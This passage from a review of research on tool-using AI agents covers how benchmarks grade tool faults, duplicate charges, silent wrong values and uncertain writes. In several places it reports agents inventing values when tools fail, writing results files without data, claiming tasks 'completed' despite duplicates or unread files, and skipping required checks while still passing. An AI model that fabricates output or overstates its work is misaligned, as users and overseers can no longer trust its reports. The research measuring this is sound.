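| Benchmark | What goes wrong with the tools | What determines the grade | Would a duplicate charge fail the run? |
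|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Errors for invalid requests only | Whole final database and required facts | Yes, if it leaves an extra record |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Phone settings that need fixing | Conditions at the end of the run | Only if it breaks a condition |
| ToolSandbox | Errors caused by settings, such as no cellular service | Milestones and minefields | Only if a guardrail or minefield covers it |
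| AppWorld | No injected faults | Assertions about the final database | Only if an assertion rules it out |
| BFCL version 3, basic multi-step tasks | No injected faults | Final state of the environment | Yes, if it changes the state that the grader compares |
| ToolEmu | Whatever the emulating model writes | Safety risks from misused tools | Only if the emulated record shows it |
| WebArena, as graded in WAREX | No injected faults | Answers and page addresses | Not if the answer and address are right |
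| WAREX | Delays, error pages, missing scripts | The underlying benchmark's evaluator | Depends on that evaluator |

A test for duplicates could reuse several of these graders. The tester would need to add lost replies and check that each grader compares the records where a duplicate would appear.

### What the final state leaves out

Even with the right faults, the final state can hide how an agent reached it. Suppose a grader checks that the customer's subscription has been extended and that the customer has paid a net $1,200. In each of these four runs, the charge times out once:

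| What happened | Charges made | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost; agent finds the charge and extends the subscription | 1 | Pass |
| Reply lost; agent charges again, notices and refunds $1,200 | 2, with one refund | Pass |
| Request lost; agent charges again without checking | 1 | Pass |
| Reply lost; agent has no way to check, so it stops and reports the problem | 1 | Fail |

When an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds the extra charge, a grader that checks only the balance passes the run. A comparison of the whole database, as in τ-bench, would fail it because the extra charge and the refund are still on record. But it would give the same failing grade to an agent that never refunded the money.

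The agent that charged again without checking was lucky that the request was lost. If the reply had been lost instead, the same decision would have charged the customer another $1,200. The agent that stopped acted sensibly if the service accepted no idempotency key and offered no way to look up the charge, but it gets the same grade as an agent that forgot to extend the subscription. Sah and colleagues also criticize benchmarks that inspect only the final answer, because these benchmarks can pass a blind retry and fail a safe stop.

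*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured a related kind of luck in runs without injected faults. In one example, an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says they booked this morning. The agent cancels the reservation without looking up the booking time. If the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct and the run passes, but the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied.

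To find these latent failures, Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, software that turns a written policy into code that checks each write. They replayed this code for every write in a finished run and noted the information it requested, such as the booking time. If the agent had not already obtained that information from a tool, they counted a latent failure.

One study ran six models 200 times each on a corrected set of τ²-bench airline tasks. Each model made a call that could change the database in 85 to 144 of its runs. In 8% to 17% of those runs, the final state was correct even though the agent had skipped a required check. OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model had the highest rate, at 17 of 98 runs.

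These rates depend on the accuracy of the detector. One researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand and found latent failures in 7% of them. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, and the researchers used it for the main results. A program written by GPT-5.1-Codex reported 17% for one agent and 20% for another, but most of its detections were false alarms. The rates may also depend on which tools the agents had. The lookup agents skipped most often was for a flight's status, which used one of two tools the researchers had added to the benchmark.

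A tester could grade retries with a similar method, checking for every repeated write whether the agent had reused the original idempotency key or looked up the first attempt. A retry that did neither would count as a failure even if it did no damage.

### Counting effects in paired runs

UndoBench, by Sah and colleagues, measures duplicates directly. It pairs each faulted run with a fault-free one. One checker inspects the final state, and another reads an effect ledger, where the test records every change in the simulated services. The agent cannot see this ledger.

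The ledger counts changes to the outside world, which can differ from the number of requests. A charge repeated with its original idempotency key, for example, appears in the ledger once. The number of duplicates in run *i* is

dup<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max(0, commits(*k*) − 1)

where commits(*k*) is the number of times the run changed target *k*, such as a particular subscription. Two renewals of the same subscription therefore count as one duplicate. The rule suits tasks that require each change once. If a customer really did want to make two identical purchases, the tester would need a rule that could tell them apart.

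Let *N* be the number of pairs. *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the fault-free run in pair *i* succeeds and 0 otherwise, and *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is the same for the faulted run. *D* is the number of pairs in which the fault-free run succeeds, and miss<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of required effects that never occur in the faulted run. The main measures are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Conditional recovery success | Σ *C*<sub>*i*</sub>*F*<sub>*i*</sub> / *D* |
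| Duplicate rate | pairs with dup<sub>*i*</sub> > 0, divided by *N* |
| Missing-effect rate | pairs with miss<sub>*i*</sub> > 0, divided by *N* |
| Exactly-once rate | pairs with *C*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1, *F*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1, dup<sub>*i*</sub> = 0 and miss<sub>*i*</sub> = 0, divided by *D* |

Conditional recovery success leaves out pairs in which the agent fails even without a fault. The duplicate rate includes those pairs, so the two rates can't be added directly.

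The graders also need testing. Sah and colleagues tested theirs on 72 prepared cases, including duplicates, missing changes and changes in the wrong order, and the graders classified every case correctly. An early analysis had nevertheless reported an exactly-once rate of 0% for every method, because the software had left one field of its results empty. The researchers recovered the correct rates from the raw log of changes without rerunning any agents.

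### What UndoBench found

The main study's 2,880 pairs covered 12 workflows, two models, two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, with 20 repetitions of each combination. In every faulted run, a change took effect but the reply was lost. The success rate was 83.5% without faults, and conditional recovery success was 46.7%. The exactly-once rate was also 46.7%, because the final-state checker already rejected any run with a duplicate.

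Duplicates occurred in 53.3% of trials under naive retry, in which the harness repeated a failed call up to three times, with a longer pause each time. This figure is weak evidence about the judgement of language models, since the harness imposed the retries. The two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, were also small by current standards.

The average duplicate rate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Five workflows, including renewing a service agreement and paging an engineer, had no protection against repeats, and naive retry caused duplicates in all 400 of their trials. It caused duplicates in 60% of trials for a subscription renewal and 35% for a wire transfer, but none for a database migration, because the database rejected the second attempt.

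A test that loses only replies is also biased toward agents that never retry, because the change has always taken effect and not repeating it avoids every duplicate. Sah and colleagues later tested a harness that checked whether a change had taken effect before retrying. In seven of the 12 workflows it could not find out, so it did not retry, and conditional recovery success was 100% in all seven. If the request had been lost instead, not retrying would have left the work undone. A fair test therefore needs both lost requests and lost replies, as in Li's paired worlds.

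Naive retry was still unsafe when Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with more capable commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Together, the two models succeeded in 79.2% of fault-free runs, but under naive retry their conditional recovery success was 21.5%, and 58.4% of trials had duplicates.

GLM-5.2 had a lower duplicate rate than Gemini 3.8 Flash (51% against 66%), but it also left required changes undone more often (31% of trials against 18%). A run that never makes a change cannot duplicate it, so the lower duplicate rate does not clearly show that GLM-5.2 behaved more safely. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 12 workflows. The 95% interval for conditional recovery under naive retry was 3% to 44% for Gemini and 0% to 50% for GLM. These results do not measure how often frontier models cause duplicates when they decide for themselves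 whether to retry.

### Before, during and after the write

The commercial models were also tested with faults at other points. Across all 12 workflows, conditional recovery under naive retry was 78% when the fault came before the change and 21% when it came after the change but before the reply. The gap was almost the same, 79% against 22%, when only trials in which the agent could do the task in both experiments were counted.

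Four of the workflows involved several changes, so a fault could interrupt them partway. Conditional recovery success on these four was:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

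If the fault occurs before the change, there is nothing to duplicate, and the more elaborate methods have no advantage. If it occurs after the change, checking helps because it can show that the work is already done. The hardest case is a fault partway through, such as a renewal that charges the card but fails to extend the subscription. Repeating everything duplicates the finished part, and an idempotency key for a single call cannot restore a half-finished sequence. Naive retry caused duplicates in 82.5% of the trials interrupted partway through.

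All the successful recoveries from interrupted changes came from one workflow, which moved users to a new version of a cloud service. The harness detected that the new version was already running, skipped the step of starting it and let the agent redirect the traffic. Checking did not help in a workflow that prepared a software release with Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, because the interruption had left a lock file that blocked further changes and the harness did not remove it.

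## Do agents notice when a tool fails, returns nothing or returns a wrong answer?

An agent can only retry, investigate or warn the user about a failure it has noticed. A timeout is easy to notice because the model receives an error message. A silent fault is harder to notice because the tool returns a wrong, stale or incomplete result that looks normal and carries no error message. For example, suppose the renewal agent looks up the price before charging the customer, and the lookup returns $840 instead of $1,200, on time and in the right format. If the agent charges $840, the company loses $360 even though every call succeeded.

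### Noticing, replanning, recovering and repeating

A run can fail because the agent missed the problem, or because it noticed the problem but found no way around it. Kraishan used four measures to separate these cases. The tasks came from the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn set, which simulates file systems, share trading, travel booking and other services.

| Measure | What counted |
|---|---|
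| Noticing | The agent's next message treated the tool's result as a problem |
| Replanning | The first action after the fault used a different tool or different arguments |
| Recovery | The simulated services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run of the same model |
| Repetition | The agent called the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault |

A language model judged whether the agent had noticed a problem, without being told whether the trial contained a fault. Its judgments matched a human's on 86% of the 92 trials that both coded. An agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing.

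Replanning is not always better than repeating the call. Each timeout in this experiment happened only once, so repeating the call unchanged was the right response, but an agent that did so scored zero for replanning.

### Explicit errors and silent faults

Kraishan tested six models, which were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning. Agents noticed 91.3% of faults that came with an explicit error. They noticed timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at rates within one percentage point of each other, although each fault calls for a different response. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% off or a list with one item missing, agents noticed in 58.8% of trials.

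Even 58.8% is probably too high, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of corrupted results without noticing the corruption, they detected only about 44% of them: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8). The same rough correction lowers the rate for explicit errors only slightly, to 88%.

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025), an earlier and much smaller experiment, compared two kinds of wrong tool output. Agents built on o3, GPT-4 and a smaller version of GPT-4 did five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. When the tool returned obvious nonsense, the agents still gave the right answer in 37 of 45 runs, usually by ignoring the tool and working it out themselves. When the tool returned a slightly wrong value, they gave a wrong answer without any warning in 24 of 45 runs. These models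 are now old, but the pattern matches Kraishan's, and Mazumder and Lia, using AgentCheck, also found that most failures were silent.

Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover. Kraishan's agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% where they did not, but this comparison is misleading because corrupted values were the hardest fault to notice and did little damage to the final state. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. When Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, which could be due to chance.

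The recovery measure also misses some errors. It compares the state of the simulated services, so it would detect a charge of $840 but not an agent that told the customer the wrong price. After a corrupted value, agents recovered in 60.4% of trials, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs.

Agents repeated tool calls in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but they usually changed the arguments each time. They made three identical calls in a row in less than 2% of trials. Changing the arguments is sensible for a search but risky for a payment, since a service may treat a reworded request as a new one.

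### Do reasoning models do better?

Extended reasoning did not help agents notice faults in Kraishan's tests, which compared each reasoning model with its sibling on the same task and fault across 450 pairs. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but replanned 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within the range of chance.

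Most of the difference came from the Qwen3 family. Its reasoning version detected faults 16.6 percentage points less often than its non-reasoning version and replanned 17.8 points more often. The gaps for Claude and DeepSeek were smaller and less certain. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model generate alternatives more than it helps the model check results. Alternatively, reasoning models may have noticed some problems and changed course without mentioning them, which would count as replanning without noticing. Either way, the results give no reason to expect a reasoning model to recover more often.

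### ToolMaze: four kinds of fault

Kraishan's wrong values lasted for only one call. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, also varied how long a fault lasted. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools, and it combines two distinctions:

| | First call only (transient) | Every call (permanent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "Service temporarily unavailable". The agent should try again. | "Tool permanently removed". The agent should use another tool or stop. |
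| **Implicit** | One impossible answer, such as a negative stock count. The agent should ask again. | An impossible answer every time. The agent should use another tool or stop. |

A quarter of the tasks have only one route to the goal, and the rest offer alternative tools. The faults occur at planned steps and return fixed responses, so every model faces the same faults.

Zhu and colleagues report three measures. The success rate covers the whole task. The recovery rate covers only runs that met the fault, and counts those in which the agent retried, switched tools or stopped as appropriate, even if it failed the task later. The recovery cost penalises wasted calls. For a successful run it is

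cost = 1 − *c*\* / *c*

where *c* is the number of calls from the fault to the end of the task and *c*\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. An agent that makes eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. A failed run has a cost of 1.

Each model faced the faults twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that warned of tool failures. Success rates for four of the nine models were as follows, with the rate under the warning after each arrow:

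| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% → 65.3% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% → 44.3% | 22.8% → 25.3% | 9.5% → 9.3% | 7.3% → 9.0% |
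| Qwen3.5 397B | 42.0% | 42.3% → 48.8% | 18.8% → 24.0% | 3.3% → 9.5% | 2.3% → 6.0% |

An agent can recover from either transient fault by calling the tool again. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 49% of runs when the fault was explicit and about 6% when it was implicit. Since the same action would have worked in both cases, most of that gap probably comes from failing to recognise the bad result. Across all nine models, even with the warning, the recovery rate was 54 points lower for implicit transient faults than for explicit ones.

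This looks much worse than the small effect of corrupted values in Kraishan's study. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. ToolMaze tasks chain five or more calls, and later tools use the output of earlier ones, so one bad value can ruin everything after it. Many of the values Kraishan corrupted were only read, so a wrong one could leave the final state unchanged.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released more capable models since this test, so the rates may be out of date. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points in fault-free success but only 4.9 points in recovery. These models came from four developers and differ in more than size, so the trend is weak evidence about newer systems.

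### Why did a warning help in one study and not the other?

Kraishan also added a line to the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning, telling it to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The share of silent faults it noticed barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

The warning in ToolMaze was more specific. It told agents that tools might return unexpected data, and told them to check that the fields were present, the values made sense and the types suited the next step. It also mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and explained when to stop and report the problem. The instruction about stopping may account for some of the gain under permanent faults, because stopping counted as success when a task had no alternative route, while the standard prompt only told agents to complete everything. That instruction cannot explain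 the gain under transient faults, where the agent had to call the tool again.

The corrupted values also differed. Many of ToolMaze's broke a physical or logical rule or contradicted themselves, so a careful reader could spot them from the reply alone. A price of $840 is plausible on its own, so the renewal agent would need something to compare it with, such as last year's invoice. An instruction to check does not provide that information.

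The choice of models could also matter. The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success under implicit transient faults more than sixfold but had no effect on MiniMax M2.7's. Kraishan tried the extra line on only one pair of models. Testing both prompts on both kinds of corruption, with the same models, would separate these explanations.

### The cost of suspicion

A warning can also make an agent reject good data. Zhu and colleagues tested their warning only in runs with a fault, so they did not measure this effect. Kraishan checked for false alarms and found no increase, but the warning in that study had no benefit either.

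*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests the opposite error, failing to use a tool that works. In 750 of its tasks, the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably learned in training, and the correct response is to use the tool's value. The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, did so cleanly in 86% of these tasks. Most failures happened because the model never called the tool, which occurred in 12% to 29% of tasks. Seventeen of the 19 models called the tool but ignored its result in less than 6% of tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30%.

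A surprising but correct value can look the same to an agent as a corrupted one. An agent that rejected every surprising value would do well in Kraishan's test but badly in Soni's. It can do well in both only if it has a second source to check or the corrupted value is obviously impossible.

### Does it help to name the fault?

If agents fail because they don't recognise the fault, telling them about it should help more than giving them extra time. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested this with ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks. Each contains one of five hazards:

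- the tool's behaviour no longer matches its documentation;
- the call gets garbled on its way to the tool;
- the tool crashes or times out;
- the result comes back in an unexpected format;
- different sources disagree.

The researchers checked that every task could still be solved, for example by retrying, using another tool or comparing sources. The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. Models did best with changed formats, solving 58% on average, and worst with garbled calls, solving 26%.

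After the first failed call, models tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs and gave up immediately in less than 12%. How often a model retried had little relation to its score. GPT-4o and the much more successful Doubao both retried often. Retrying helps if the service was briefly down, but not if a field was renamed.

Tian and colleagues then tested five models on 200 tasks, offering help after a failed attempt. Ten more rounds of interaction raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with more rounds and 77.5% with the explanation. Working tools would have raised success by about 35 to 50 points, so the explanation recovered most of the loss.

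This is good evidence that diagnosis is the main difficulty in these tasks. It doesn't show what prompting could realistically achieve, because the explanation came from the people who planted the fault. Both kinds of help also depended on knowing that the first attempt had failed, and a deployed agent with a plausible wrong answer usually has nobody to tell it that.

### The same error in a different place

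Agents don't always respond correctly, even to an explicit error. Woo and colleagues examined how models responded to three kinds of error. The correct response was to repeat the same call after a temporary error, change the arguments after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one. They fixed their plans before collecting the data but put only one part in a public registry.

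When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in a user message, those five almost always responded correctly, except that Llama models had trouble stopping after permanent errors. Llama 3.1 8B stopped in 0 of 60 such cases even when told "Do not call any tool again", but in 59 of 60 when the advice came in a new user message after the failed call.

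Woo and colleagues built the safer version, which keeps the failed call and adds a new message, into the software that runs the model. When the software recognises a common error text, it adds a sentence of advice. This raised the pass rate on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks, perhaps because improving one decision is not enough to change the outcome of a long task.

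Failure to recognise errors again limited the software. It gave correct advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and no advice for most of the others. A version given the exact fault that the testers had injected did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its advice in the tool's reply, which had worked less well in the earlier experiments.

The advice given to the model for temporary errors is that retrying "is expected to succeed". Retrying some writes is dangerous, so Woo and colleagues recommend this advice only for calls that are safe to repeat.

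### When a tool returns nothing

An empty result is harder to interpret than an error because it may be a correct answer. Suppose the renewal agent searches for a customer's recent charges and receives an empty list marked "ok". There may have been no charge. The agent may also have searched with the wrong customer number or dates, or searched a copy of the records that has not yet been updated, like the Sent folder in Li's simulated mail service. The agent can therefore report that the search found no charge, but it cannot conclude from the empty list alone that the customer has not been charged.

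An agent can check an empty result by searching for a record that should exist, such as last year's renewal. If that is missing too, the search is probably at fault. If it appears, the customer number is right, but a recent charge could still be missing because the search is reading an outdated copy of the data.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured what a model tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, for values such as an account balance or a stock level, forced it to call a tool, and made every reply unusable. A response counted as dishonest if it invented a value, passed on a corrupted one as the answer, read missing data as zero or "none", or gave a false reason for not answering. The main analysis covered 688 questions, 86 for each type of failure:

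| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | 0% |
| Reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Reply without the required field | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Unreadable value | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

The model was always honest when the tool reported an error. It did worst when the tool returned something else where the answer should have been. Only one of the 5,111 responses in the wider study gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

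The 8.1% for empty results is probably too low for the renewal agent's search. An empty reply clearly doesn't answer a question about the size of a balance, because that needs a number. But if the question is whether a customer has paid, an empty list seems to support the answer "no".

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by prompting the model to write a line before answering that stated whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. A simple program can read this line and stop the agent from acting on a failed lookup. But since every tool reply in the benchmark was unusable, a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. Adding good replies to the test would show how often the line leads a model to reject them.

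### Filling the gap with an invention

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card (published test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists related failures that Anthropic tests its models for, including hallucinated inputs, disclaimed tool results and important omissions. Mythos Preview did better than the other Claude models tested on nearly every measure of honesty, but that general improvement doesn't show how often a model invents output when a tool fails.

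An agent can fill in missing data from memory. In one of Iannillo's tasks, the agent had to work out how many years ago gravity was discovered. When the tool that returns today's date was unreachable, the two GPT-4 models used 2023 as the current year. This could make the answer wrong even if the arithmetic was correct.

The pressure to produce a result may matter as much as the error message. Gemini 2.5 Flash never invented a value after an explicit error when it only had to answer a question. Woo and colleagues asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service, write the results to a file and run tests on the file. When the service refused access, the agent had no data to write, but it still produced a results file in two of six runs with Qwen3 8B and three of six with Qwen3 32B. With the advice added in a new message, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs and never wrote a file.

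## What do agents do when an action may or may not have taken effect?

An agent that notices a timeout still doesn't know whether its request took effect. If the $1,200 charge times out, the agent can look up the customer's charges, send the request again, ask a person or stop.

In Sah and colleagues' test of naive retry, the harness repeated every failed call. Li instead let nine models decide what to do and recorded their choices.

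### The LIMBO benchmark

Li's benchmark, LIMBO, simulates a company's social media accounts, billing, tickets, email, database and software deployments. Its twelve task templates describe ordinary office work, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance team, or refunding a duplicate charge without touching the original. The longest task needs about ten writes across five services. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once.

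The agent can make up to 40 tool calls. Besides the services' own tools, it has three general ones. It can wait, which advances a simulated clock. It can ask a simulated human operator, who checks what actually happened to every failed write and replies after 15 simulated minutes. It can also finish by reporting a status of "completed", "partial" or "failed" and listing any operations whose outcome is uncertain.

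LIMBO's twelve faults fall into seven groups:

| Fault | What the agent receives | What happens to the write | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout or server error | Nothing | Check, then retry |
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | Takes effect | Check, then move on |
| Misleading server error | Server error (HTTP 500) | Takes effect | Check, then move on |
| Late commit | Timeout | Takes effect after 90 seconds or, in a variant, after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Retry with the same key, or wait and ask the operator |
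| Interrupted batch | Timeout | First half takes effect | Check, then add only the missing rows |
| Redelivery | Success | Takes effect twice | Send a key with the original request |
| Explicit refusal (four faults) | Temporary error, rate limit, lasting outage or renamed field | Nothing | Wait and retry, report the outage, or correct the field |

Li took the idea of pairing identical timeouts with different hidden outcomes from Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026). According to Li, Sun tested five models on 81 software-engineering templates and found that they retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. LIMBO includes outdated lookups and partly completed writes, which Sun's tests did not cover.

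A program grades each run from the effect ledger, so no language model has to judge whether the agent succeeded. Requests in progress when the agent finishes still take effect, as they would in reality, so the agent can't avoid a duplicate by finishing early.

The main experiment accounts for 7,484 of Li's 25,930 episodes and uses every fault except the late commit with a variable delay.

### A careful agent that posted twice

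In one recorded run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on two social platforms, open a ticket and email a summary. Its first attempt to post on LinkedIn timed out. It then listed the latest LinkedIn posts, found no announcement, posted again and got a success message. It listed the posts once more, opened the ticket, sent the email and reported the task as completed.

The original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the company ended up with two announcements. The simulated LinkedIn always returns an up-to-date list, so the agent's check was accurate at the time. If the original request had been lost, the same steps would have produced one post.

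Given the same task and fault, GPT-6 Astra also listed the LinkedIn posts, but then asked the operator instead of posting again. The original post appeared long before the operator's answer was due, and the run ended with one announcement.

GPT-5.4 mini made a simpler mistake in another run. It sent an email, received a server error and sent the email again without checking. The first copy had already gone out, and LIMBO's emails cannot be recalled.

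### How often each fault led to a duplicate

Li classed six of the models as frontier models and two, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, as weaker. The ninth, GPT-4.1, finished only 87% of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the combined results. The share of runs with a duplicate was:

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
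| Misleading server error | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | 56% | About 70% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models did well after a lost acknowledgement because they nearly always checked before acting, and the check showed that the write had taken effect. They did worse after a misleading server error, perhaps because an error message looks more like proof of failure than a timeout does.

When the request had never run, agents still completed the task in 99% of runs, so a general reluctance to retry doesn't explain the low duplicate rate for lost acknowledgements. Agents caused duplicates in 0.6% of those runs, in 0.4% of runs with an explicit refusal, and in none of the runs without a fault.

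The same habit of checking first often failed to prevent duplicates when the write took effect after the timeout. In 297 runs, the agent resent the write within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those runs ended with a duplicate. In another 123 runs, the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and every run ended with a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents allowed for the published delay before a write appears in a search or listing, but they counted it from the timeout. The delay starts only when the write takes effect, so they checked too early.

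In 84 late-commit runs, agents never re-sent the write, and it took effect exactly once in about 99% of them. Doing nothing further is enough in a late commit because the original request eventually goes through.

Agents sometimes caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether a write had taken effect. One simulated platform, X, offers no list of posts. When a write to X succeeded but returned an error, frontier models asked the operator in 87% of runs and caused duplicates in 13%. For other non-idempotent writes, the duplicate rate was 28% where lookups were up to date and 31% where they lagged. Lookups seem to have given agents false confidence. However, this comparison relies on a single platform and on an operator who always knows whether the write took effect.

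The redelivery rate was almost the same for every model because the agent receives an ordinary success message and has nothing to react to. The only protection is an idempotency key on the original request or a write that is already idempotent. The 74% therefore mostly reflects how many of the writes Li tested had neither protection, and a company with different tools could see a very different rate.

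### Differences between models

The models differed most on faults that a lookup could reveal, which were lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and interrupted batches:

| Model | Duplicates when a lookup could reveal the outcome | Duplicates after a late commit | Exactly-once success, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 75% |
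| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 51% |

GPT-6 Astra's low rate after late commits is probably a real advantage over Claude Opus 5.5, since its 95% interval is 13% to 42% and Claude Opus 5.5's is 51% to 82%. Most of the other differences in that column are too small to rank the models, because the runs come from only twelve templates. The results were stable when Li repeated 868 episodes: in 96% of them, both runs gave the same result on whether a duplicate occurred.

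Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model, the tool's contract and the type of fault. Where a lookup could reveal the outcome, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late commits and redeliveries, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. This split is exploratory because Li added it after the planned analysis, which pooled all these faults and attributed 9% of the explained variation to the model. Still, the split fits what the agents could observe. A better model can make more use of a lookup that shows the truth, but it cannot detect a request that is still in progress.

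These shares also depend on which models are tested. In a separate experiment with only frontier models, the model's share fell to 39% for faults that a lookup could reveal, because those models behaved more alike.

### What agents report afterwards

The agents' final reports gave no sign of most of the duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate. The agent gave the status "completed" in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

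Not all of these reports were careless. Li's figures imply that roughly 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redeliveries. After a redelivery, the agent had seen only a success, so it had no evidence that its report was wrong. An agent whose request committed late, however, had seen that request time out and could have listed it as uncertain.

Agents also make false reports when their tools work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows it hasn't. On AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. Some had read the data, changed nothing and declared the task done. Language models used as judges tended to accept such claims because they treated a confident closing message as evidence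 of success, a problem that an effect ledger avoids.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review sets of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. These agents could have reported the gap because their histories showed which files they had opened, whereas an agent whose request the network delivered twice would have no record of the duplicate.

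Agents didn't seem to be more careful with irreversible actions either. After an ambiguous fault in LIMBO, they repeated an irreversible write, such as an email, without checking whether it had taken effect in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. The difference could be due to chance (90% interval −1.6 to 8.5 percentage points).

### Removing the instruction to act exactly once

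The sentence at the end of every LIMBO task may itself have made agents cautious. To find out, Li removed it for six models, kept everything else the same and compared matching runs:

| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that a lookup could reveal | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

For faults a lookup could reveal, most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51%. The frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The rate for redelivery hardly changed, as expected for a fault the agent never sees.

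The sentence reduced task completion little, if at all. When the request had never run, agents completed the task in 98% of runs with the sentence and 100% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, two rewordings of the general system prompt changed the duplicate rate by at most about one percentage point.

An employee who asks an agent to renew a subscription is unlikely to add that the customer should pay only once. The rates in the main experiment are therefore probably lower than they would be with ordinary instructions, especially for weaker models.

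### Justified retries and lucky ones

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores an agent's decision separately from the outcome, because retrying without checking can turn out well by luck. It counts a retry as justified only if an idempotency key makes it harmless or there is proof that the original request did not run and never will. A lookup that finds nothing is not enough if the data may be outdated or the request may still be in progress.

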